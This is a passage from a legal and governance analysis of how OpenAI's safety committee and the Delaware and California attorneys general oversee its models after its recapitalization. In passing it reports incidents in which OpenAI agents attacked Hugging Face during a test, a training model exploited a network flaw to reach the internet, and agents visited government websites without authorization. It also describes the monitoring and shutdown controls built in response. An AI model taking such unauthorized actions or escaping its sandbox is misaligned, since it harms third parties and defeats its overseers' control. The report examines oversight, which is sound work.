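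The coalition's paragraph numbers give a rough idea of what Jennings left out. The coalition matched Delaware's first paragraph to California's second, so Delaware probably did not include the promise to keep the headquarters in California. Between the terms on directors' duties and the mission-only rule, California has one paragraph on the charitable assets held in California and another on the Foundation's right to approve major decisions. Delaware has only one paragraph there, probably on the approval right, which Jennings had far more reason to include. Delaware's paragraph 10 is in the same position as California's promise about risks to teenagers, so it may cover the same subject. If these guesses are right, the two states obtained nearly the same terms, apart from those that concern California itself.

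Jennings also seems to have expected information that OpenAI had not promised. Delaware Public Media reported that OpenAI had to add two independent members to the Safety and Security Committee, including a safety expert, whom Jennings expected to report any issues immediately. Her office's list requires only that two directors not sit on the PBC's board, and Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, already counted as one. It does not require the second to join the committee or know anything about AI safety, or require any director to report problems to a state.

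A director might still go to the attorney general, but directors usually have to keep board business confidential, and one who went without the board's agreement would be taking a risk. Requiring OpenAI itself to report serious safety incidents within a few days would have been much safer. After the Hugging Face attack in 2026, Jennings's office resorted to a subpoena.

### What the review examined

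Jennings began by writing to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2024 to ask for more information about reports that the nonprofit might convert into a for-profit company. Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that she could in theory challenge the plan, with billions of dollars of investment at stake. Her outside lawyers and her financial adviser, Moelis, mattered because OpenAI had its own lawyers and bankers, and few state charity regulators ever have to value a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

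According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings focused on whether safety would take priority over profit, whether the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC, and whether the nonprofit would get fair financial terms and fair access to OpenAI's technology.

Delaware's attorney general got most of what she wanted on safety, at least on paper, through the mission-only rule. The rule's main limit, which Not For Private Gain regretted, is that it does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. If OpenAI lobbied against a safety law, for example, the PBC's directors would probably say that they could consider shareholders' interests.

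The Foundation kept more control than the December 2024 plan would have left it, but it can no longer direct the whole business as it could before the recapitalization.

Fair treatment is the hardest to judge from outside. The Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold over 15 years. In January 2025, a figure of about $30 billion had circulated for the nonprofit's stake, which Not For Private Gain put at between 9 and 19 percent of the company. The Foundation ended up with a larger percentage than that, although much of the increase in dollars came from OpenAI's higher valuation. In exchange, it gave up its claim to all profits above the investors' caps. That claim would have been worth an enormous sum if OpenAI succeeded on the scale its founders hoped for, and very little otherwise.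 OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the loss it makes up for.

Jennings gave Delaware Public Media a slightly different financial aim, that the charity "be capitalized sufficiently to fulfill that mission". This is an easier test to meet than fairness, because a charity with $130 billion can pay for a great deal of work and may still have sold something worth more. California's memorandum does address fairness, since Bonta relied on OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Jennings's office did not include a valuation in its announcement.

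The warrant also conflicts with Jennings's first aim. Not For Private Gain warned that the tenfold target would give the Foundation a reason to favor speed when caution might serve the public better. The warning seems right about the incentive, though the directors would not profit personally from the warrant, and the Foundation's ordinary shares already give it a reason to want growth.

Critics also thought Jennings and Bonta had applied the wrong test. Legal experts cited by Obsolete said OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. Jennings's three aims concern what the nonprofit kept and what it was paid, and a deal could meet all three without advancing the mission. Not For Private Gain concluded that this deal plainly did not advance it. In Jennings's defense, she was only deciding whether to sue, and an attorney general can reasonably accept good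 terms instead.

### Why Delaware matters beyond its own list

Delaware law governs the duties of both boards' directors, even under California's memorandum. Bonta and OpenAI agreed in paragraph 5 that the Foundation's directors owe their duties "in accordance with Delaware law", and paragraph 1 refers to both boards' duties under that law. A San Francisco judge deciding whether the Foundation's directors had been loyal to the mission would therefore apply Delaware's rules. The mission-only rule also depends on Delaware's corporate statute, which puts a company's board in charge of its business unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise.

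Jennings's authority over the Foundation does not depend on her statement either. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that under Delaware law the attorney general clearly polices whether charities keep to their missions. The Foundation's 2020 certificate of incorporation commits it to its mission and makes its property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. Even if a court decided the statement created no new obligations, Jennings could still sue directors who had neglected that mission.

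Jennings oversees the PBC mainly through the Foundation. If the PBC's directors skipped a safety test to release a model before a competitor did, she could ask why the Foundation's directors had allowed the release and kept the people responsible on the PBC's board. Most of the Foundation's directors sit on both boards, so they would often be answering for their own decisions. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, saw some benefit in this overlap, according to Obsolete. Directors who sit on both boards still owe a duty to the mission, and the attorneys general can enforce it.

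Jennings's clients are "all of humanity", but the people who can instruct or dismiss her are Delaware's voters, who number fewer than a million. Oversight therefore depends heavily on how willing she and her successors are to confront one of the most valuable companies incorporated in their state. Jennings told Delaware Public Media that she hoped not to have to sue OpenAI but was "not shy" about it.

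## The Safety and Security Committee's power to stop a model release

Jennings and Bonta left it to the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board to judge the safety of OpenAI's models. The Delaware Department of Justice called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety for the whole OpenAI enterprise. Formally, the committee can stop the PBC from releasing a model even if the PBC's managers want to release it. How well this power protects the public depends largely on who the committee's members are and how early they learn about a dangerous model.

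### Where the committee gets its authority

OpenAI announced the committee in May 2024. That September, Peters reported in The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that it would become an "independent Board oversight committee" able to delay launches over safety concerns. This was more than a year before the recapitalization, so the attorneys general preserved the committee and its veto rather than creating them. OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have removed both by ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

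The committee's powers come from a unanimous written consent dated September 15, 2024. Such a consent lets a board act without a meeting if every director agrees. California's memorandum quotes one phrase from it, which makes the committee responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the nonprofit and the companies it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". The rest was not public in November 2025, when Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to release it, so outsiders cannot tell how many members must agree to block a model or whether managers have to bring every model to the committee.

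Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the business, so a committee of its board could give instructions. The consent was no longer enough afterward because the PBC has its own board, and a committee of another corporation has no automatic right to overrule it. In paragraph 9 of the memorandum, OpenAI therefore promised that the Foundation and the PBC would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. If the PBC ignored the committee, it would then be breaching that contract.

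This contract isn't public either, and the memorandum describes it vaguely. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", but the parties did not describe that practice. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee oversaw "major model releases" and could delay one until safety concerns were resolved. If that was the practice, the PBC could argue that it may release minor updates without the committee's approval.

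Paragraph 11 has no such limit. It authorizes the committee to require "mitigation measures", including "halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can require a halt even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

The committee can stop a release even when the model's risks fall below OpenAI's own thresholds, which is useful because those thresholds are set for disasters. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers smaller disasters, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot that encouraged a few teenagers to harm themselves would fall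 far below both thresholds, but the committee could still hold it back.

The committee would also keep this power if OpenAI changed the thresholds. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the policy because its models were approaching or crossing limits that largely dated from 2023. A more permissive version would let more models pass OpenAI's internal process, but it would not oblige the committee to accept them.

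### What the mission-only rule adds

Paragraph 8 of the memorandum applies the mission-only rule to "all actions and decisions" committee members take in that role, and to the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. If the committee blocked a model's release, the PBC's directors could not cite lost revenue as a reason to resist.

Not For Private Gain reads this wording as part of the definition of a safety and security issue, so that anything the committee decides counts as one. That reading seems right, and it stops the PBC's directors from calling a release date a commercial question so that they can consider profit.

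The rule also protects cautious directors. If a shareholder accused them of sacrificing profit for safety, they could answer that the PBC's certificate of incorporation forbade them to consider profit.

But the rule doesn't tell a director what the mission requires. A director could sincerely believe that releasing a powerful model benefits humanity because the model might help scientists, its revenue might pay for safety research, or a delay might let a less careful competitor take the lead. Not For Private Gain pointed to a March 2025 policy submission in which OpenAI described its mission in terms of helping people solve hard problems. A director who sees the mission that way will think that delay harms humanity.

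The mission-only rule also would not necessarily stop committee members from considering the Foundation's warrant when they decide on a release, because the Foundation is supposed to spend its money on the mission. To prove that a director had broken the rule, a state would probably need emails or minutes in which the director talked about shareholders, and few directors would put that in writing.

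### How a model gets to the committee

Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests new models for three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. For example, a model that can automate cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets meets the High threshold. A model meets the Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

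OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The table shows the steps from a model's first tests to its release under the April 2025 version of the framework.

| Step | Who takes it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
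| Test the model and judge whether it has reached High or Critical | OpenAI, sometimes with outside testers | Findings, published with the release |
| Describe the model's capabilities and safeguards in two reports | OpenAI | Findings, published with the release |
| Review the reports and recommend whether to deploy | Safety Advisory Group | Not public |
| Accept or reject the recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | The outcome, but not the discussion |
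| Approve the release, require more safeguards or halt it | Safety and Security Committee | Not public |
| Release the model | The PBC | Public |

The tests leave much to judgment. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI runs quick evaluations as proxies for real danger, then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model. It has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

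The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. As OpenAI explained when it updated the framework, the group assesses the risk that would remain with safeguards in place and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what changes might make it unacceptable. The committee could use this document to compare the stated conditions with what happens after the release.

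The Safety and Security Committee is the first body in this process that is not part of management. OpenAI's introduction to the framework describes its role only as "oversight" of the leadership's decisions. That could mean approving each release in advance or reviewing a few decisions afterwards, and only the first would reliably stop a dangerous model. The memorandum's phrase "effective approval right" suggests advance approval. So does a September 2026 TechCrunch report, relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, that said the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra.

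The time the committee gets to consider a model is not publicly known and may be short. OpenAI released Astra in early September, about four weeks after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. In those weeks the committee would have had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for a model that might be able to attack well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it was releasing models more often than ever. Directors with other jobs could easily come to rely on the company's summary.

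### Releases, training and internal testing

The parties to the memorandum probably used "release" to mean making a model available to people outside OpenAI. That would include a limited launch to selected customers, but not training runs, internal tests or use by OpenAI's own staff.

A committee that could only block releases could not have prevented some of OpenAI's worst incidents in 2026, because they happened before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a test. On September 20, a model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology news site.

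The committee's oversight power gives it a stronger basis for controlling earlier stages, because it covers "model development and deployment". Development must include training. Deployment probably includes use by employees, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of November 18, 2026, has separate sections on "internal deployment" and "external deployment". The approval right in paragraph 9 also extends to actions relating to safety and security "as described above", and the passage above it covers development and deployment. If the contract follows the memorandum, the PBC may well need the committee's approval to start a dangerous training run.

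The PBC could reply that the committee oversees "processes and practices", meaning the rules for training rather than each run. It could add that the memorandum describes mitigation measures "up to and including" halting a release, which suggests that halting a release is the strongest measure available.

This argument is weakest where OpenAI's own policy forbids a run. The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If managers continued anyway, the committee could surely insist that they follow the policy, because that is what overseeing safety practices means. It is much less clear whether the committee could stop a run that the policy allowed. Paragraph 11 gives the committee that power over releases, but there is no similar sentence about training.

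Internal use deserves as much attention as training. IT Home reported that OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. A model with this access could do serious damage without being released. If a model's cyber capability is High, OpenAI's policy requires safeguards against the model misbehaving before large-scale internal deployment. Even on a narrow reading of its powers, the committee should be able to check that those safeguards exist.

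In an emergency, though, the committee is too slow to stop a model itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described OpenAI's new monitoring system, which inspects a model's activity continuously and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI later built a "Control Room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to IT Home. Directors could not convene that quickly. Their useful role is to decide in advance when staff must stop a model and, afterwards, whether it may start again.

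### The committee's members and staff

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He does not sit on the PBC's board, and future chairs will not be allowed to either. He can observe meetings of that board and its committees, and he receives anything its directors are told about AI safety and security. This is good access, but it mostly covers what managers have chosen to tell the board, so a concern that never left the company's research teams would not reach him this way.

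Paul Christiano, whose appointment in September 2026 met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director, also joined the committee. Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano would also be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. The memorandum requires this only of the chair.

Christiano is an unusually well-qualified overseer. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, which studies whether a model could threaten the people who made it. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He did not think the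 industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that developers should slow down if necessary, so he is unlikely to approve a model just to protect a launch date.

The other members are probably less independent of the business. They have to come from the Foundation's board, where the nine directors besides Kolter and Christiano also sit on the board of the PBC, whose models the committee reviews. If the committee has five or more members, the PBC's directors are in the majority.

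Those nine directors also control the Foundation's board, which presumably chooses the committee's members. They could replace Kolter with another director who sits only on the Foundation's board, or fill the committee with people who rarely object. The memorandum does not require them to warn California of a change in the committee's membership.

Even a committee willing to stop a release would need help. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain argued that part-time directors could not realistically supervise thousands of employees on their own, and urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts. It is unclear whether the Foundation has done so. The Foundation can borrow the PBC's employees, but those who expect to return to the company soon may be reluctant to criticize a colleague's model.

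Outside testers could give the committee better evidence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the alignment of the company's models and its safeguards and monitoring. If these organizations report to the committee as well as to management, the committee will have evidence that did not come from OpenAI's own teams.

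### Is the Foundation's control real?

The overlap between the two boards gives critics a strong argument that the Foundation's control is illusory. The coalition Not For Private Gain thought that even conscientious directors would struggle to remember which duties they owed in which role. If most of them were loyal mainly to the PBC, it wrote, the Foundation's power to choose the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless". The power would then mainly help those directors keep their positions against large shareholders such as Microsoft, rather than protect the public.

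Obsolete questioned how independent the directors were even of OpenAI's business partners. It found that four of the eight people on the PBC's board in October 2025 plausibly did not qualify as independent. Sam Altman was the chief executive, and Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or stood to gain from its success. The article also pointed out that OpenAI had a string of scandals while the nonprofit had full control, at least formally.

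Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize the campaign against the restructuring, called the mission-only rule and the committee's power to halt a release the deal's two "silver linings". His coalition called the Foundation's approval rights over safety decisions the most important improvement on OpenAI's original proposal.

The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the critics are mostly describing the directors and the other side is mostly describing the law. The committee has real legal power, since the PBC must give it a contractual right of approval and may not consider profit when it responds. In an ordinary company, the board may overrule a safety committee for the sake of profit. But the committee has to choose to use its right, and most of the people who choose its members also help run the business. Christiano's appointment weakens the critics' case but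 doesn't refute it, since he has only one vote.

It would be better if most of the Foundation's directors had no role at the PBC. The attorneys general asked for only two such directors, enough to give the committee an independent chair and one ally. In any dispute that reached the full board, the other nine directors could outvote them.

### Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI slowed or stopped work on its most capable models several times in the second half of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and resumed it only after checking each case. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It applied its strictest controls to Astra,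 and a significant number of Astra projects had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

Help Net Security and the Free Press Journal attributed all of these steps to the company and did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, though their reports do not rule out a role for it. Some Astra training continued on systems that met the new security requirements, and under the *Preparedness Framework* someone had to decide whether those requirements were strict enough for a model that might be at the Critical level. That would have been an obvious question for the committee, but there is no public account of whether its members considered it.

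OpenAI then released Astra in early September. Of these accounts, TechCrunch's report on Christiano's appointment comes closest to connecting the committee with that decision. It gave Astra as an example of the releases on which the committee has the final say, but did not report that the members had voted on Astra or attached any conditions. TechCrunch also noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents. OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his view of the company's approach to safety.

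The clearest example of a blocked release came on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised security concerns, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would take unauthorized actions. The article did not mention the committee.

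These accounts credit OpenAI's management and researchers, not the committee. Committee members may still have asked the questions that led managers to withdraw the model, or managers may have expected the committee to refuse and decided not to ask. The committee also oversaw OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack. But an outsider would see much the same thing if its members had agreed with whatever managers proposed.

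The real test of the committee's power would be refusing a release that managers wanted, but no such case is publicly known. In September 2026 managers had good reasons of their own to be careful, because their agents' unauthorized visits to government websites were in the news and a White House meeting on AI was due the next day. The committee would matter more if a competitor were about to launch and there were no scandal encouraging caution.

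### What the attorneys general learn of its decisions

Bonta receives the committee's contract and advance notice of material changes to its authority, so he should know what the committee is allowed to do. But the memorandum does not explicitly give him a right to see the committee's minutes, its rulings, or a list of the models it has considered. If the committee stopped reviewing smaller releases without formally giving up the power to review them, OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report.

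The regular meetings could fill this gap better. The memorandum gives Bonta's office access to the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee and to senior people from the PBC, but not to the Safety and Security Committee. Unless Kolter or Christiano also belongs to the Mission and Strategy Committee or volunteers to attend, Bonta's staff could go to every scheduled meeting without speaking to anyone who had voted on a release. They can put a release on the agenda, but they may hear about it only from the managers who wanted the release.

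Jennings's position is probably no better. Her office's summary of Delaware's conditions describes the committee's powers in some detail but mentions no requirement to give her a record of how the committee uses them.

Not For Private Gain argued that both attorneys general can, in principle, intervene if the committee approves a dangerous model for commercial reasons. To do so, they would have to know why its members approved it. When Christiano joined the board, he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His committee's decisions do not yet meet that standard. The attorneys general could help by asking the committee for a short written ruling on each major release.

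## What the attorneys general could do about a breach

Neither attorney general can fine OpenAI for breaking one of the conditions. They would have to go to court, where they could rely on the commitments OpenAI made in October 2025, on their older powers over charities, or on both. The charity laws give the states better tools for investigating a breach than the commitments do, and more ways to remedy it.

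### Suing on the memorandum

Under paragraph 24 of the memorandum, the San Francisco Superior Court resolves any dispute, and the Foundation has accepted that court's jurisdiction. Bonta could go to court without first warning OpenAI or giving it time to fix the problem. He would need to show that the Foundation had broken a promise, but not that anyone had acted dishonestly.

OpenAI's lawyers might argue that some of the terms aren't promises, but the argument would be weak. It would rest on the label "Representations", which the California Attorney General and OpenAI gave the terms and which lawyers normally use for statements of fact. On that reading, paragraph 11 described the Safety and Security Committee's powers in October 2025 and did not guarantee them for later years. However, the parties wrote "It is therefore agreed" above the list, and under paragraph 11 the committee "has and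 will continue to have" its authority. Paragraph 25 excludes any understanding that the parties left out of the text, so neither OpenAI nor the Attorney General can rely on private agreements or assurances from the talks.

The larger problem is that the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Contract damages compensate for a loss, and California would struggle to put a figure on what it loses when OpenAI skips a meeting. Bonta would probably ask a court to order the Foundation to do what it had promised. That order would be much stronger than the memorandum, because a judge can punish anyone who disobeys it. States that settle a lawsuit often have the judge enter the settlement as an order, so that they can ask for punishment without suing again if the company breaks it. Bonta had no lawsuit to settle in 2025, so he would have to sue and win before he had such an order.

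### California's powers over charities

In paragraph 28 Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". He therefore keeps all his powers under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, whether or not OpenAI has broken the memorandum. The act covers charitable corporations and other legal entities that hold property for charitable purposes, according to Justia's *2009 California Government Code* (2009). The Foundation can hardly deny that the act covers it, since it agreed in the memorandum that it holds charitable assets in California.

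The act's power to investigate is broader than anything in the memorandum. Under Public.Law's *Government Code section 12588*, the attorney general may investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, and may order any agent, trustee, corporation "or other person" to answer questions under oath and produce documents. That wording should cover the PBC and its engineers, although the PBC never signed the memorandum. The questions must relate to the charity's purposes, but this is a mild restriction when the charity exists to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. OpenAI could more easily dispute which records it must provide. The section lists books, memoranda, papers and evidence of assets, which probably includes the logs of a safety test, but it is less clear whether the state's experts could run a model themselves.

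If the investigation finds a violation, Bonta can go to court to secure compliance with the act, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 12591*. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12598* lists several other laws he can use against a charity, including California's statutes on unfair competition and false advertising. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the state might obtain a penalty if it persuaded a judge that OpenAI's breach was also an unlawful or unfair business practice. Bonta relied on the same law, together with public nuisance, when he sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

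Section 12598 also makes the defendants in a charity case pay the state's reasonable legal fees and costs, including the cost of auditors and experts. The judge divides the bill between the charity and any individuals the state has sued, so directors could have to pay some of it themselves. Paragraph 20 of the memorandum covers the cost of experts only for transactions that require the 21-day notice, and section 12598 partly fills that gap. If the judge finds the suit frivolous, however, the judge can order the state to pay the charity's costs.

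The attorney general can also suspend or revoke the registration of a charity that violates the act, but breaking the memorandum would not be enough by itself. Suspension would be an odd response to an unsafe model, because it would disrupt the Foundation's grants while the PBC kept selling the model.

Another California statute could help but may not apply. It makes a nonprofit corporation subject "at all times" to examination by the attorney general, who can sue if the corporation has departed from its purposes, according to Justia's *2007 California Corporations Code Article 5. Examination By Attorney General* (2007). OpenAI could argue that this part of the code covers only nonprofits incorporated in California. Bonta would be safer relying on the Supervision Act, because the memorandum's recitals apply it to the Foundation as an out-of-state nonprofit.

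### Delaware's powers

Jennings would bring her case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, where judges decide most disputes about the state's corporations without juries. She would sue on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice says she represents, and argue that the Foundation's directors had failed in their duty to its mission. The judge could block a decision, undo it, or order the directors to act.

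Even if the Delaware attorney general's statement of no objection is not a binding contract, it would be useful evidence, because directors who had accepted a condition in writing would struggle to argue later that the mission did not require it.

Jennings can also demand information. Her office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in 2026 (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

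Under section 284 of Delaware's corporation law, the attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. This is Delaware's most drastic power, and Jennings is very unlikely to use it. Revoking the Foundation's charter would destroy the body that is supposed to control the PBC, and a court would then have to find another charity to take its shares and its right to appoint directors. Revoking the PBC's charter would break up a company that millions of people use and many investors own. A judge would almost certainly ask why a narrower order would not be enough.

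### Getting from the Foundation to the PBC

The PBC trains and releases the models, but the states' strongest legal claims are against the Foundation. Only Bonta and the Foundation are parties to the memorandum, and paragraph 23 limits its terms to the parties. Renny Hwang, who signed it, works for the business as deputy general counsel of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but he signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", so his signature binds the Foundation and not his employer.

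The timing may explain this. Bonta's office and OpenAI concluded the memorandum on October 27, 2025. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC filed its certificate of incorporation the next day.

Delaware's law on public benefit corporations doesn't fill this gap. Only shareholders who own a minimum share of the stock can sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. Not For Private Gain therefore warned that under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, only shareholders could have acted if the PBC grossly disregarded the mission. The limit on who can sue may not apply to the mission-only rule, which forbids the PBC's directors to balance anything against the mission on safety issues, but a state would be taking a risk if it built its case on that.

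The attorneys general could act more reliably through the Foundation. It owns about 26 percent of the PBC's shares, easily enough to sue, and it also has a contract with the PBC and can replace the PBC's directors. If the Foundation failed to use these rights when the mission plainly required it, Jennings or Bonta could sue the Foundation's directors.

Acting through the Foundation is slower than suing the PBC directly, and it depends on directors who mostly sit on both boards. But that overlap would help the states if a judge ordered the Foundation's directors to make the PBC withdraw a model, because nine of the eleven people receiving the order would also be on the board that had to carry it out.

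### A model released over the committee's refusal

Suppose the committee refuses to approve a model because its safeguards are too weak, and the PBC releases it anyway. The PBC has broken its contract with the Foundation. If the Foundation does nothing, it has broken the memorandum, because paragraph 9 promises the committee an "effective" approval right. The PBC's directors have also broken the mission-only rule if they released the model for the revenue, but that would be harder to show.

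The basic facts would be easy to prove because the release is public, the refusal should be in the committee's minutes, and Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano could testify about it without having to explain a vote on the PBC's board. The Foundation could ask a judge to enforce its contract within days. If its directors declined, Bonta could ask the San Francisco court to order them to, and name the PBC as a second defendant so that the order also covered it. Jennings could ask the Court of Chancery for a similar order, arguing that directors loyal to the mission would not let the business ignore its safety committee.

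The likely remedy is an order to withdraw the model until the committee approves it. OpenAI could comply quickly if the model ran only on its own servers. But if it had published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run a copy, a court could not recover the copies people had already downloaded.

Time would therefore be the main obstacle. OpenAI does not have to tell either state that the committee has refused a model, so Bonta and Jennings might find out from a leak weeks after the release. The PBC would also probably argue that the model was a minor update that had never needed approval. Bonta would answer with the contract that defines the committee's approval right, which OpenAI had to give him under paragraph 9. Releasing a refused model is the breach the states would be most likely to win on, if they heard about it early enough.

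### A committee weakened without notice

In a hypothetical breach, the Foundation's board limits the committee in January to models at the Critical level, the higher of OpenAI's two danger thresholds. Bonta's office first learns of this at a quarterly meeting in April. The Foundation has broken paragraph 11, which requires advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. If it also amended its contract with the PBC, it should have sent Bonta the new version promptly.

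Bonta could prove the breach from documents alone. A board resolution dated January, with no earlier letter to his office, would be most of the evidence he needed. If OpenAI did not hand over the resolution, he could demand it under the Supervision Act.

A judge who found only a failure to give notice might order the Foundation to send the notice late and leave the change in place, so Bonta would do better to argue that the Foundation had no right to make the change. Under paragraph 9 the committee "will have" the powers the board gave it in September 2024, and under paragraph 11 it will "continue to have" the power to halt releases. OpenAI would reply that a duty to announce changes makes no sense unless the board may make them. On the most natural reading, the board may change how the committee works after giving notice, but may not take away its power to halt a release. A judge who accepted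 that reading would restore the committee's authority over less dangerous models and might order the Foundation to have the committee review the ones released since January.

Jennings has less to go on in her office's public summary, which mentions advance notice to her only of "significant changes in corporate governance". The full statement appears to follow California's wording on the committee more closely. Her better argument would be that the Foundation's directors had given up one of the charity's main protections and received nothing in return. The directors would answer that they had considered the matter carefully and wanted the committee to concentrate on the worst risks, and a judge might accept that.

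The main obstacle in both states is finding out about a breach, especially if managers sent the committee fewer models and the board never passed a resolution.

### A committee that approves everything

Suppose the committee approves forty releases in a row over two years, most after a short call and a summary written by managers. This could do more harm than either of the other breaches, and it would be the hardest to take to court. The memorandum authorizes the committee to stop a release but does not require it to spend any particular time on a decision or consult anyone.

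The states would have to rely on the directors' general duties. Paragraph 5 of the memorandum helps Bonta a little, because it obliges the Foundation's directors to further the mission and to act with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. He could therefore sue for breach of the memorandum, but he would have to prove much the same things as Jennings would in Delaware.

A long run of approvals would not be enough to prove a breach. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control "is illusory because there is no evidence" of it ever imposing its values on the business. That lack of evidence is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but managers may have withdrawn the worst models before the committee had to vote on them. A court would want to know how long the members met, whether they read the test results, and whether they ever questioned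 the people who ran the tests. Only insiders can answer, so the power to take evidence under oath would matter more than any clause of the memorandum. If the committee had kept the written records that Not For Private Gain asked for in 2025, the state could learn much of this from them.

Even with good evidence, the legal standard favors the directors. Delaware judges rarely overrule directors who made an informed decision in good faith, even one that turned out badly. They are harsher on directors who made no real attempt to oversee a serious risk, but the state would still have to show something close to bad faith. A committee that met regularly and listened to Kolter would probably meet the standard, even if its judgment was poor.

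If the state won, the judge would be more likely to order a better process than to cancel forty approvals. The Foundation might have to hire staff for the committee, keep records of its reasons and bring in outside reviewers. The two sides would probably agree to similar terms before a trial, because the directors would not want to testify about how little they had read.

### Taking back the decision not to object

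Bonta's promise in paragraph 22 not to object was conditional on his having all the material facts, so he can still object if OpenAI hid any of them.

A later breach would not make the information OpenAI gave in 2025 false. If OpenAI canceled its quarterly meetings in 2027, for example, Bonta could sue over that, but to reopen the recapitalization he would need further evidence, such as emails proving that OpenAI had never intended to hold the meetings.

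Objecting would also achieve much less now that the deal has closed. To reverse the recapitalization, a judge would have to cancel shares held by investors and employees, including some who bought them from earlier holders and knew nothing about any false statement. Smaller corrections are more realistic. For example, a court might award the Foundation more shares if OpenAI had concealed facts about the nonprofit's old claim on profits, or change the committee's powers to match OpenAI's description if that description had been false.

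Bonta would also have to avoid undermining his own agreement. If he treated the deal as void, OpenAI could argue that its commitments were void too. He would have a good answer, because under paragraph 27 the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing, but he would be safer enforcing it and also asking for corrections. Jennings would face the same difficulty with less protection, because she has no signed contract to hold OpenAI to.

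The threat to object might still give the attorneys general some leverage before OpenAI sells shares to the public, because the company would have to tell investors about a serious dispute over its structure and would want to settle it quickly. Bonta has time to choose when to act, since section 12596 of the Government Code generally gives the attorney general ten years to sue over charitable assets.

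### Musk v. OpenAI and the limits of private suits

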